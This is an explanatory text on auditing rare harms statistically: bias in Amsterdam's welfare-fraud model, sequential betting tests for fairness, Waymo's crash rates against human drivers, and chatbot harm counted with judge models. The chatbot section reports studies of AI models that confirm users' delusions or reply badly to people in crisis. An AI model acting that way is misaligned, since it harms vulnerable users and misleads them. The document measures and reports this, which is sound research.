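In the 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations than before, but the share that found a problem barely changed.

The extra investigations probably occurred because the model was trained on data in which half the cases were problems. Such a model tends to flag too many people when problems are rarer, and the city could have raised the threshold to correct for this. The reversal in who was wrongly flagged is harder to explain.

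The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account. It reports that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts may use different baselines. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the model's results could only be compared with those from earlier months. The Pulitzer Center article, however, says a human reviewed each application alongside the model.

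The project team wanted about 12 more months of testing. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city couldn't rule out discrimination with certainty. The council agreed in April 2024.

### Was the reversal more than chance?

The published articles give the gap between women and men as a percentage, without the number of people wrongly flagged in each group. How strong the evidence from a 22% gap is depends on those numbers. Lighthouse Reports put its underlying tables in an online repository. The table below assumes 800 men and 800 women, and uses the logarithmic method from the hiring example to calculate an interval for the ratio. The last column gives the probability of a swing at least this large from the earlier test, in which men fared 14% worse, if the underlying gap had not changed and the earlier test was equally precise.

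| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | 95% interval for the ratio | Probability of the swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 49 | 0.82 to 1.84 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 98 | 0.93 to 1.62 | 0.10 |
| 160 | 195 | 1.01 to 1.47 | 0.01 |

The 22% gap is statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged at least about 18% of the men. That is possible, since the pilot flagged too many people, but the gap alone doesn't show that it happened.

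The direction of bias also reversed for several other groups, but these reversals add limited evidence. People without Dutch citizenship and people with a non-Western nationality are largely the same people, so their two reversals provide little more evidence than one would. The reporters' data also divides applicants in eight ways. If the comparisons were independent, a fair model would fail at least one of eight tests at the 5% level about a third of the time.

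Even a swing too large to be due to chance wouldn't show that the correction caused it. The applicants in 2023 differed from those of 2021 and 2022, and investigators may have judged live cases differently from those in a reinvestigation that had no consequences. The data also has faults, since the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

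The city had reason to check for bias throughout the pilot, because any bias would harm real applicants. But an ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the auditor runs it once. If the auditor of a fair system tests five times at even intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. With ten tests it is about 19%, and an auditor who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually get one.

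The chance of a false alarm across five looks is less than 25% because each look includes the data from the one before. If there is no false alarm after 1,280 applications, there probably won't be one after 1,600 either.

One remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and apply a stricter limit at each. With five looks, a limit of 1% at each keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 5%. Because each look includes the data from earlier looks, a limit of about 1.6% is strict enough to hold the overall rate to 5%. Other schedules start with a very strict limit and relax it later, so that only a very large gap ends the audit early.

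These schedules control the false-alarm rate only if the auditor sticks to the plan. If Amsterdam had used all five planned looks and then given the team another year, any further test would have pushed the rate above 5%. A sequential test keeps its stated false-alarm rate no matter how often the auditor looks or when they decide to stop.

### A test that works like a bet

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a sequential test as a game. An auditor who suspects that a system is unfair starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new pair of results, one from each group. After each pair, the auditor multiplies the wealth by:

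payoff = 1 + λ × (result for group A − result for group B)

The results lie between 0 and 1, and λ is the size of the bet, which the auditor must fix before seeing the pair. In a welfare audit, the result could be 1 if the model wrongly flagged the person and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the auditor bets that women fare worse, with λ = 0.4:

| Pair | Woman | Man | Payoff | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
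| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.65 |

The auditor concludes that the system is unfair once wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate, so the threshold is 20 for a rate of 5%. From 1.65, reaching 20 would take eight more pairs in a row like the first.

The rule works because nobody can expect to profit from fair bets. If the system treats both groups alike, the average payoff is 1, so the auditor's expected wealth stays at 1 however the auditor bets. If such a system gave the auditor a 6% chance of reaching 20 at some point, an auditor who planned to stop there would have an expected wealth of at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2. Expected wealth can't exceed 1, so the chance of reaching 20 can't exceed 1/20, or 5%. This limit, a case of a theorem called Ville's inequality, holds however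 many times the auditor checks the results.

A constant bet of 0.4 would be a poor choice for most audits. Chugg and colleagues use a formula that starts the bet at 0 and adjusts it after each pair, between −0.5 and 0.5, based on which group has done worse so far, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the direction of the bias. The expected number of pairs needed grows roughly with 1/gap², much as in a fixed-size test.

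The method would have been too slow for Amsterdam's pilot. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, wealth would typically take about 2,400 pairs to reach 20, even if the auditor had known the best bet from the start. The pilot had only about 800 pairs, after which wealth would typically be under 3.

If funding runs out before wealth reaches 20, the auditor can draw a random number uniformly between 0 and 20 and reject the hypothesis that the system is fair if wealth is at least that high. A wealth of 10 gives a 50% chance of rejection. This keeps the error rate at 5%, but the auditor can do it only once, and an alderman would struggle to explain it to a council.

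An auditor can also allow for small gaps by subtracting a tolerance from the difference in each round. They split the starting money between two games, one for each direction of the gap, and reject fairness if either game multiplies its stake by 40. The closer the true gap is to the tolerance, the longer the test takes.

### How the betting test performed

Chugg and colleagues compared their method with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times to measure how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one. They used data on credit defaults, health insurance and the US census, and ran the permutation test on each new batch of results.

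Without a correction for repeated testing, the permutation test raised far too many false alarms. It was sometimes faster than the betting test, but only when its false-alarm rate was above 50%. Halving the significance level with each batch corrected the false-alarm rate but made the test slow. The betting test stayed within its stated false-alarm rate and was almost always the fastest at any given false-alarm rate.

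The researchers also switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 rounds. The betting test still worked, while even the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded its 10% limit on false alarms. In another experiment, the data came disproportionately from certain regions. The betting test took longer than it did with a random sample, but it still beat a permutation test that used a random sample.

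The guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by the timing of investigations. A wrong flag becomes known only after an investigation, so if investigations of innocent women finish sooner than those of innocent men, early results will make a fair model look biased against women. The auditor could avoid this by waiting until every case from a given week is closed. The test also can't correct an investigator's wrong decision.

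### Monitoring that can also end in a pass

A betting test of this kind can show that a system is unfair, but low wealth doesn't show that it is fair. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes an audit with two simultaneous bets, one against the claim that the system has no failures of the kind under test and the other against the claim that the auditor will find one. The audit can end in a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result. In one experiment, the audit detected failures in a language model that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes.

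Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, also let the audit stop with either verdict. Their method compares how well the data fits a gap inside the legal tolerance with how well it fits a gap outside it. When a model's gap was near the tolerance, the audit often ran out of queries before reaching a verdict. Seeing the model's scores as well as its decisions could save many queries in some audits, but it helped little when the gap was near the tolerance. Unlike the betting test, their method has no exact guarantee on its error rates.

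A city could also publish a running confidence interval. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes intervals that are reliable at any single moment from wider ones that are reliable at all moments together. A city that plans to act the first time an interval excludes zero needs the wider ones.

A monitor can't guarantee much about the future without assumptions. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) finds that a monitor can easily track fairness over a finite series of outcomes without any information about how its surroundings will change, but not over an endless one. A record of last year's applicants describes only those applicants, and next year's may differ.

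### When to stop

No pilot could meet Groot Wassink's condition of certainty that the model didn't discriminate. A city can realistically aim only to pass an equivalence test, for example one showing that the rate of wrong flags for women is between 0.8 and 1.25 times the rate for men. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of each group, Amsterdam would need about 3,800 women and 3,800 men for an 80% chance of passing. At the pilot's pace, the extra year would have brought about 4,000 to 6,000 applications in total, so it might well have left even this comparison unsettled. Comparisons involving smaller groups would have taken longer.

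Waiting also harms people. If 5,000 more people applied, half of them women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, that would be 555 people. About 55 of the women would not have been flagged if the model had the same error rate for women as for men.

But stopping the model doesn't stop wrongful investigations, because caseworkers make mistakes too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city went back to a process with its own biases. If the 22% gap was noise, Amsterdam may have dropped a model that was no worse than its staff. The harm from waiting for more results is therefore the harm the model does beyond what caseworkers would have done. The city could have measured this difference by randomly assigning applications to the model or to caseworkers.

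A city can reasonably pause a pilot on weaker evidence than it would need to condemn the system. It could suspend the model when the auditor's wealth reaches 10, accepting a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, and investigate the cause while caseworkers take over. It should also set a maximum number of applicants before the pilot starts, so that an inconclusive pilot doesn't go on indefinitely.

### Should the city have tried it on claimants?

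Amsterdam arguably did what a careful government should. It first tested the model without consequences, measured its own staff's bias, and let reporters examine the system. It spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, and stopped before the model was in routine use. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, argues that any solution will take trial and error, and asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers.

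The city's Participation Council, which included benefit recipients, had called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. In response, the city dropped variables such as age but went ahead with the pilot. De Zwart later told the city that the need for the algorithm was too poorly established to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The applicants needed the money and couldn't easily opt out, unlike the volunteers who walked past police cameras in staged tests.

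The objection is strongest against the live phase. The city could have run the corrected model silently on applications from early 2023 while caseworkers carried on as usual, then had staff review the flagged ones without consequences, as it had done before. It would probably have learned much of what the pilot revealed. A live pilot also shows how staff respond to the model's advice, but a city can wait to learn that until a silent test on recent applications has gone well.

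According to TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), Dutch agencies considering similar systems now have a voluntary guideline on profiling algorithms that covers how to measure bias. Thirty-five organizations helped develop it. Amsterdam's welfare department has no plans to try again. It promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

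## Self-driving cars: estimating the risk of death before there are enough miles

Amsterdam's pilot was too short to measure a fairly common error, and road deaths are far rarer. US drivers travel nearly 100 million miles per death, so a company can run self-driving cars for years before it has enough data to tell whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do.

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in more than ten US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five metropolitan areas for which it publishes safety figures.

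### How many miles a clean record takes

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it is at least as safe as people. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a Poisson model, which assumes that every mile carries the same tiny risk and that one death makes another neither more nor less likely. If the rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of exactly k deaths in n miles is:

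(rn)ᵏ × e^(−rn) / k!

For no deaths, this reduces to e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% at the human rate, as in the rule of three, gives the distance at which a clean record becomes convincing at 95% confidence:

n = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, but 10,000 cars would need only six weeks, according to Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*

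A single death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second raises it to 578 million. Even a fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

Proving a modest improvement takes much longer. In 275 million miles, human drivers would have three deaths on average and a fleet that is 20% safer would have 2.4, a difference that chance easily hides. To show that a fleet is safer by a share d, the expected gap between the two counts has to exceed the chance variation in the fleet's own count:

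d × rn > 1.645 × √((1 − d) × rn), so n > 1.645² × (1 − d) / (d² × r)

The 1.645 comes from one-sided 95% confidence. For a 20% improvement, the formula gives about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, the fleet would have about 44 deaths and human drivers 54. Driving that far would take 100 cars 225 years, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes from Kalra and Paddock's work. The fleet would still have only a 50% chance of passing. For an 80% chance, it would need about 11 billion miles.

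### Waymo's record so far

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from the company's published percentages and differences. The intervals are Poisson and treat the human rate as exactly known.

| Crashes through June 2026 | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
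| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. But its last category includes deaths, so at most three of its crashes were fatal, not counting any for which it was still waiting for a police report.

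Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, provide a human rate for comparison. From 2021 to 2024, human drivers in four of Waymo's areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, about twice the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At this higher rate, a record with no fatal crashes becomes convincing after 136 million miles instead of 275 million.

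Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. How strong Waymo's record is depends on how many of its three serious crashes were fatal:

| Fatal crashes | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

With one fatal crash or none, Waymo's rate would be significantly below the human one. With two or three, it would not.

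The human rate of 2.2 may also be too high for the streets Waymo uses. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo also drives more of its miles on slow streets, where crashes are less likely to kill, a fair benchmark would be lower. If the benchmark were half as high, even a single fatal crash would leave it unclear whether Waymo's rate is lower than that of human drivers.

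Up to the end of 2024, Waymo had no fatal crash in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same record, so it is only weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer.

In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The crash happened after the published data ends, and Dallas isn't one of the five areas in the comparison. If the crash were included, it would probably count against Waymo, because the method ignores fault for both kinds of driver.

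### Who did the studies

Waymo's own researchers have published two peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. Over 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Over 56.7 million miles, they compared types of crash and found the largest reduction in crashes at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026).

Swiss Re, which insures other insurance companies, worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims, which people bring against a driver they blame for a crash. Claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police, and they roughly reflect who was at fault. The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims, according to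 *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety features, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage.

The most independent study is by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. It found that the self-driving cars it examined had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

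None of these studies is fully independent of Waymo, because the company supplies the mileage. An error in the mileage would affect all of them in the same direction. But the IIHS result would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its miles threefold, which seems very unlikely.

Operators also write the crash descriptions that IIHS relied on. Jang had a language model read such descriptions from every company that files them. According to the recorded points of contact, the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these from the text. Three IIHS researchers read the reports themselves, and at least two had to agree on each, but they could still miss what a company left out.

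### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's method for calculating the human crash rate has five main steps:

1. Take police crash records and mileage estimates from the counties where its cars operate.
2. Leave out freeways and keep only passenger vehicles.
3. Count each vehicle in a crash, not each crash.
4. Give more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most.
5. For injury crashes, add an estimate of those that nobody reported to the police.

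The third step matters because a fleet's record counts crashes per fleet vehicle. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A fleet car that crashes once in 100 miles is as safe as either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with their combined rate of one in 200.

In the last step, Waymo corrects the human injury-crash rate for crashes that police never hear about. A federal estimate puts these at 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

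IIHS instead removed minor crashes from Waymo's side of the comparison. Its researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They considered the impact rather than the repair bill, because a scratched sensor could be expensive enough to meet a legal damage threshold. Across all companies, they judged 159 of 736 incidents (22%) definitely or possibly serious enough to report.

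### How far the choices move the result

The table applies different choices to the same records. The first three rows use the IIHS data, and the others use Waymo's latest injury figures.

| What the auditor compares | Waymo's rate relative to human drivers |
|---|---|
| All 372 driverless incidents with police-reported human crashes | 83% higher |
| The 64 definitely or possibly reportable incidents | 68% lower |
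| Only the 25 definitely reportable incidents | 88% lower |
| Injury crashes, with the correction for unreported ones | 82% lower |
| Injury crashes, without the correction | 74% lower |

The first comparison is wrong because it compares light scrapes with crashes reported to the police. The other choices change the size of Waymo's advantage, but none of them reverses it.

They matter more for claims about how many people the cars have saved from injury. Waymo says "at least 841 people" avoided injuries, based on 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the figure would be about 513.

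Geography can matter even more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS reports 1.27. The correction accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because IIHS averages over the whole urban region, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. Using the same standard for both kinds of driver, IIHS found that Waymo's injury crash rate in the city was 76% lower than the human rate. Waymo's own figure is 90%. Comparing Waymo's own injury rate with the IIHS human rate would give 47%, but this understates the reduction because Waymo counts minor injuries that IIHS left out.

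Robotaxis also often drive with nobody inside, so there are fewer people to be hurt in a crash. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 crashes. Jang found that someone was hurt in 44% of crashes involving an occupied driverless car, but in 14% of those involving an empty one. Across all the driverless cars, someone was hurt in 28% of crashes, compared with 66% for human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of that difference.

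If the same pattern holds in Waymo's latest data, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 72% instead of 82% if all its cars had been occupied. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by a similar amount. Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk benefits the public. But a passenger deciding whether to ride needs to know the risk for occupied cars.

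### What other crashes can show about deaths

Because deaths are rare, auditors often count a surrogate outcome, a more common event that they expect to rise and fall with deaths. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A record with no injuries or no crashes would become convincing after only a few million miles.

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, argued for counting crashes on these grounds. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags, which stop many crashes from killing people, won't disappear when cars become driverless. But software could avoid many small collisions and still hit pedestrians at full speed. What matters is how deadly the remaining crashes are:

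death rate = surrogate rate × deaths per surrogate event

A surrogate such as airbag crashes therefore measures the reduction in deaths correctly only if the average event is equally deadly for self-driving cars and human drivers. An auditor can assume much less to show only that the self-driving cars have a lower death rate. Waymo has 18% as many airbag crashes per mile as human drivers, so its death rate is lower unless its airbag crashes are, on average, at least about 5.5 times as deadly as theirs (1 / 0.18).

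Self-driving cars and human drivers have different kinds of crashes. Jang compared 828 crashes of self-driving cars with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of crashes for self-driving cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. In serious rear-end crashes, the self-driving car hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it. These differences suggest that Waymo's crashes are, if anything, less deadly than average, since many involve another driver running into a slow or stationary car.

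Serious injuries fell more than injuries overall, which supports the same conclusion. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but they can't reveal new mistakes that only the software would make.

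Head-on crashes are the main reason for doubt. Waymo had 9 in which an airbag opened, compared with an expected 13, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If all deaths came from head-on crashes, the cars would have prevented about 31% of deaths, not 82%. Under the less extreme assumption that head-on crashes are ten times as deadly as other airbag crashes, the expected reduction would still be about 71%. The surrogate evidence therefore supports a lower death rate more strongly than it supports any exact figure.

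Very minor crashes are weaker evidence. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported with other vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, and Waymo says nobody can yet estimate with much certainty how often human drivers have such crashes.

Hard braking and near misses happen often enough that an auditor could estimate their rates within weeks, but their link to deaths is less certain. A safer car could brake hard more often, because it brakes to avoid hitting a child whom a less safe car might fail to detect. Engineers could also make braking smoother without making the car safer. An auditor would first have to check that these events predict crashes for both software and human drivers, and would need the company's sensor records to do so.

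### What more miles leave open

Waymo's total includes the miles driven with all its past software. The company had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the total comes from the first half of 2026. The older miles were driven with software that the company may no longer use. Waymo is also testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5.

At the early 2026 pace of driving, a single version of the software would need eight or nine months without a fatal crash to show a death rate below 2.2 per 100 million miles. If the company updates the software more often than that, no version will drive far enough to show this. Waymo argues that splitting its data by version would leave too few crashes for a reliable comparison, and says it checks each release before deployment.

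Injury crashes can help as a surrogate for deaths. In a typical recent quarter, Waymo would expect about 33 of them. If a new software version raised the injury rate by half, a test on one quarter's data would detect the change about 80% of the time. Waymo could publish injury crashes by software version, with uncertainty intervals, even if it had to combine minor updates.

New cities raise a similar problem. Waymo plans to expand to cities including Denver, London and Munich, but its current figures come from cities without much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the cars' reliance on urban roads mapped in advance. The first results from a new city are very uncertain. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on two crashes, and the 95% interval ran from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four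 times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

The Poisson model also assumes that crashes are independent, but all the cars in a fleet can share a fault. In June 2026, a recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

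Suppose a fleet averages one death per 100 million miles. If the deaths are independent, the fleet has a 6% chance of driving 275 million miles without one. If they instead come ten at a time, from a shared fault that appears on average once in a billion miles, the chance is 76%. The average death rate is the same in both cases, but a clean record is much weaker evidence of a low death rate in the second. An auditor can look for shared faults by testing unusual conditions, such as closed ramps or failed traffic lights, rather than waiting for the faults to appear on the road.

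### Federal crash reports

Since 2021, a federal Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of vehicles with automation above the most basic level if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set up the reporting system mainly to find defects, so researchers have had to adapt the reports to measure risk.

At first, companies had to report almost any contact. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 raised the threshold for property damage closer to the one for police reports. The higher threshold makes comparisons with human drivers easier, but a fall in reported crashes after that date may reflect the new rule. Waymo (2025) noted the change in its release notes.

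The order was still in use in October 2026, when Waymo reported a crash in Atlanta. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the filing. A speeding car hit an SUV and a wall, then ran into a Waymo that had stopped to avoid it. Two people in the speeding car alleged serious injuries and went to the hospital. A reader who saw only that the injuries were categorized as "serious" could easily blame the Waymo.

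The reports are easy to misread in other ways. Several companies may report the same crash, and each may file updates, so Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents. Companies also label driverless trips differently. When Jang filtered by the most obvious label, the results included 455 crashes involving Waymo and only one involving any other company, because Cruise, a former competitor, had used a different label.

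A tow can also be a misleading sign of a serious crash, because companies often tow a self-driving car whose software won't restart, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted any crash with a tow as serious, backing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for self-driving cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes qualified as serious.

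The biggest gap is mileage, which companies don't have to report. Waymo's competitors mostly don't publish theirs, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the current system as inadequate for continuous monitoring as fleets grow. Teoh and colleagues recommend mandatory mileage reports by month and location, with separate totals for driverless and supervised trips. These reports would cost little, since companies already track their cars, and would help outside auditors more than further detail on each crash.

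### Is the average driver the right comparison?

Some critics accept that Waymo has fewer crashes but object to using the average human driver as the standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human safety bar "way too low". The human average includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe", but they consider the comparison legitimate.

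Waymo replies that the average shows how its cars change the risk on today's roads. In simulations, it also compares its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver. It can't easily do the same with real crash rates, because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

As an illustration, if impaired and distracted drivers accounted for half of injury crashes but only a tenth of the miles, all other drivers would have 56% of the average crash rate. Waymo's crash rate would then be 68% lower than theirs, compared with 82% lower than the average. Its cars would still be much safer than those drivers, but a robotaxi company with a crash rate 40% below the average would crash slightly more often per mile than they do.

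Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on self-driving cars is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Researchers have found errors in the federal records that support this objection. Better records could change the estimate of Waymo's advantage, but they are unlikely to erase it, since police reports, insurance claims and airbag counts all show a large one.

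Safer cars could still lead to more injuries if they added enough traffic. At Waymo's published injury rates, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. That calculation assumes the extra traffic doesn't make other drivers crash more often.

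## Chatbot conversations: counting rare harms with few human labels

Waymo knows when one of its cars has crashed, but someone has to read a chatbot conversation to find out whether it went badly. People can read only a tiny share of a chatbot's billions of messages, so developers rely on a judge model, an AI model that labels another system's outputs as harmful or not. When the harm is rare, the judge's mistakes can outnumber the real cases.

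### What OpenAI counted

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October:

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. The three groups overlap, so adding their shares would count some people more than once. The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

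OpenAI called the figures initial estimates that might change materially. It explained that catching a useful share of real cases means accepting some false positives. But it didn't publish the detector's error rates, the sample sizes or any confidence intervals with the estimates.

False flags affect a larger share of users than of messages, because each user sends many messages. Suppose each user sends 50 messages a week, and the detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless messages. If one flag is enough to count a user, the weekly count would wrongly include about 0.5% of users, seven times the published share for psychosis and mania. Either OpenAI's detector must be more accurate than that or the company must check further before it counts someone, but outsiders can't tell which.

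Two later OpenAI updates contain no new estimates of how common these signs are. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports better responses in difficult internal tests and explains that some risks become clear only across several conversations. A detector that reads one message at a time would miss those risks.

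### Risky conversations, bad replies and injuries

The shares in the table describe ChatGPT's users, and they would be the same even if every reply were perfect. An audit for adverse impact also has to estimate how often the chatbot replies badly and how often someone gets hurt as a result.

OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 made responses that fell short of the company's guidelines 65% less common in conversations about mental health and suicide, and about 80% less common in conversations showing emotional reliance. It didn't give the starting rates, and a 65% cut could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. If a chatbot received a million messages a day with signs of suicidal thoughts, that would be the difference between 70,000 and 7,000 bad replies a day after the update.

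The company's test scores can't fill this gap. On more than 1,000 hard mental health conversations, its automated grader scored the updated model at 92% and the previous one at 27%. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI built the new tests around cases that existing models handled poorly, so the tests' error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

Clinicians also compared more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed on 71% to 77% of responses. They were judging whether each reply was acceptable, so their agreement doesn't show how well anyone can detect a user in crisis. The agreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of replies they approved. Two clinicians approving replies at random would agree 50% of the time if each approved half of them, and 68% of the time if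 each approved 80%.

These figures don't measure injuries. A court in California has grouped mental health lawsuits over ChatGPT, but they cover only people who sued, and their claims are still unproven. Some people in crisis would have come to harm even without a chatbot, and a chatbot may have helped others. To measure injuries, an auditor would need a comparison, such as later surveys of users randomly given the old or new version of a model.

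Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has come closer to measuring effects. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to label 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, the chatbot showed severe "reality distortion potential", for example by confirming a user's delusion. The researchers separately looked for signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. The second figure includes moderate cases, so these conversations aren't a subset of the first group.

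Sharma and colleagues think their estimates of actual effects are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it. But the estimates are lower bounds only if the judge's false alarms don't outnumber the cases it misses. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 conversations, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.05%.

### How a good detector doubles the rate

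Suppose 0.1% of a million conversations are truly risky. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest:

| | Risky | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,001 | 998,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 47% of the flagged conversations are risky. Counting every flagged conversation as risky gives a rate of 0.19%, nearly double the true rate, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of all conversations correctly.

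An auditor who knows the detector's error rates can correct the count. Let θ be the true rate, s the share of risky conversations the detector catches, and w the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. Then:

share flagged = s × θ + w × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (share flagged − w) / (s − w)

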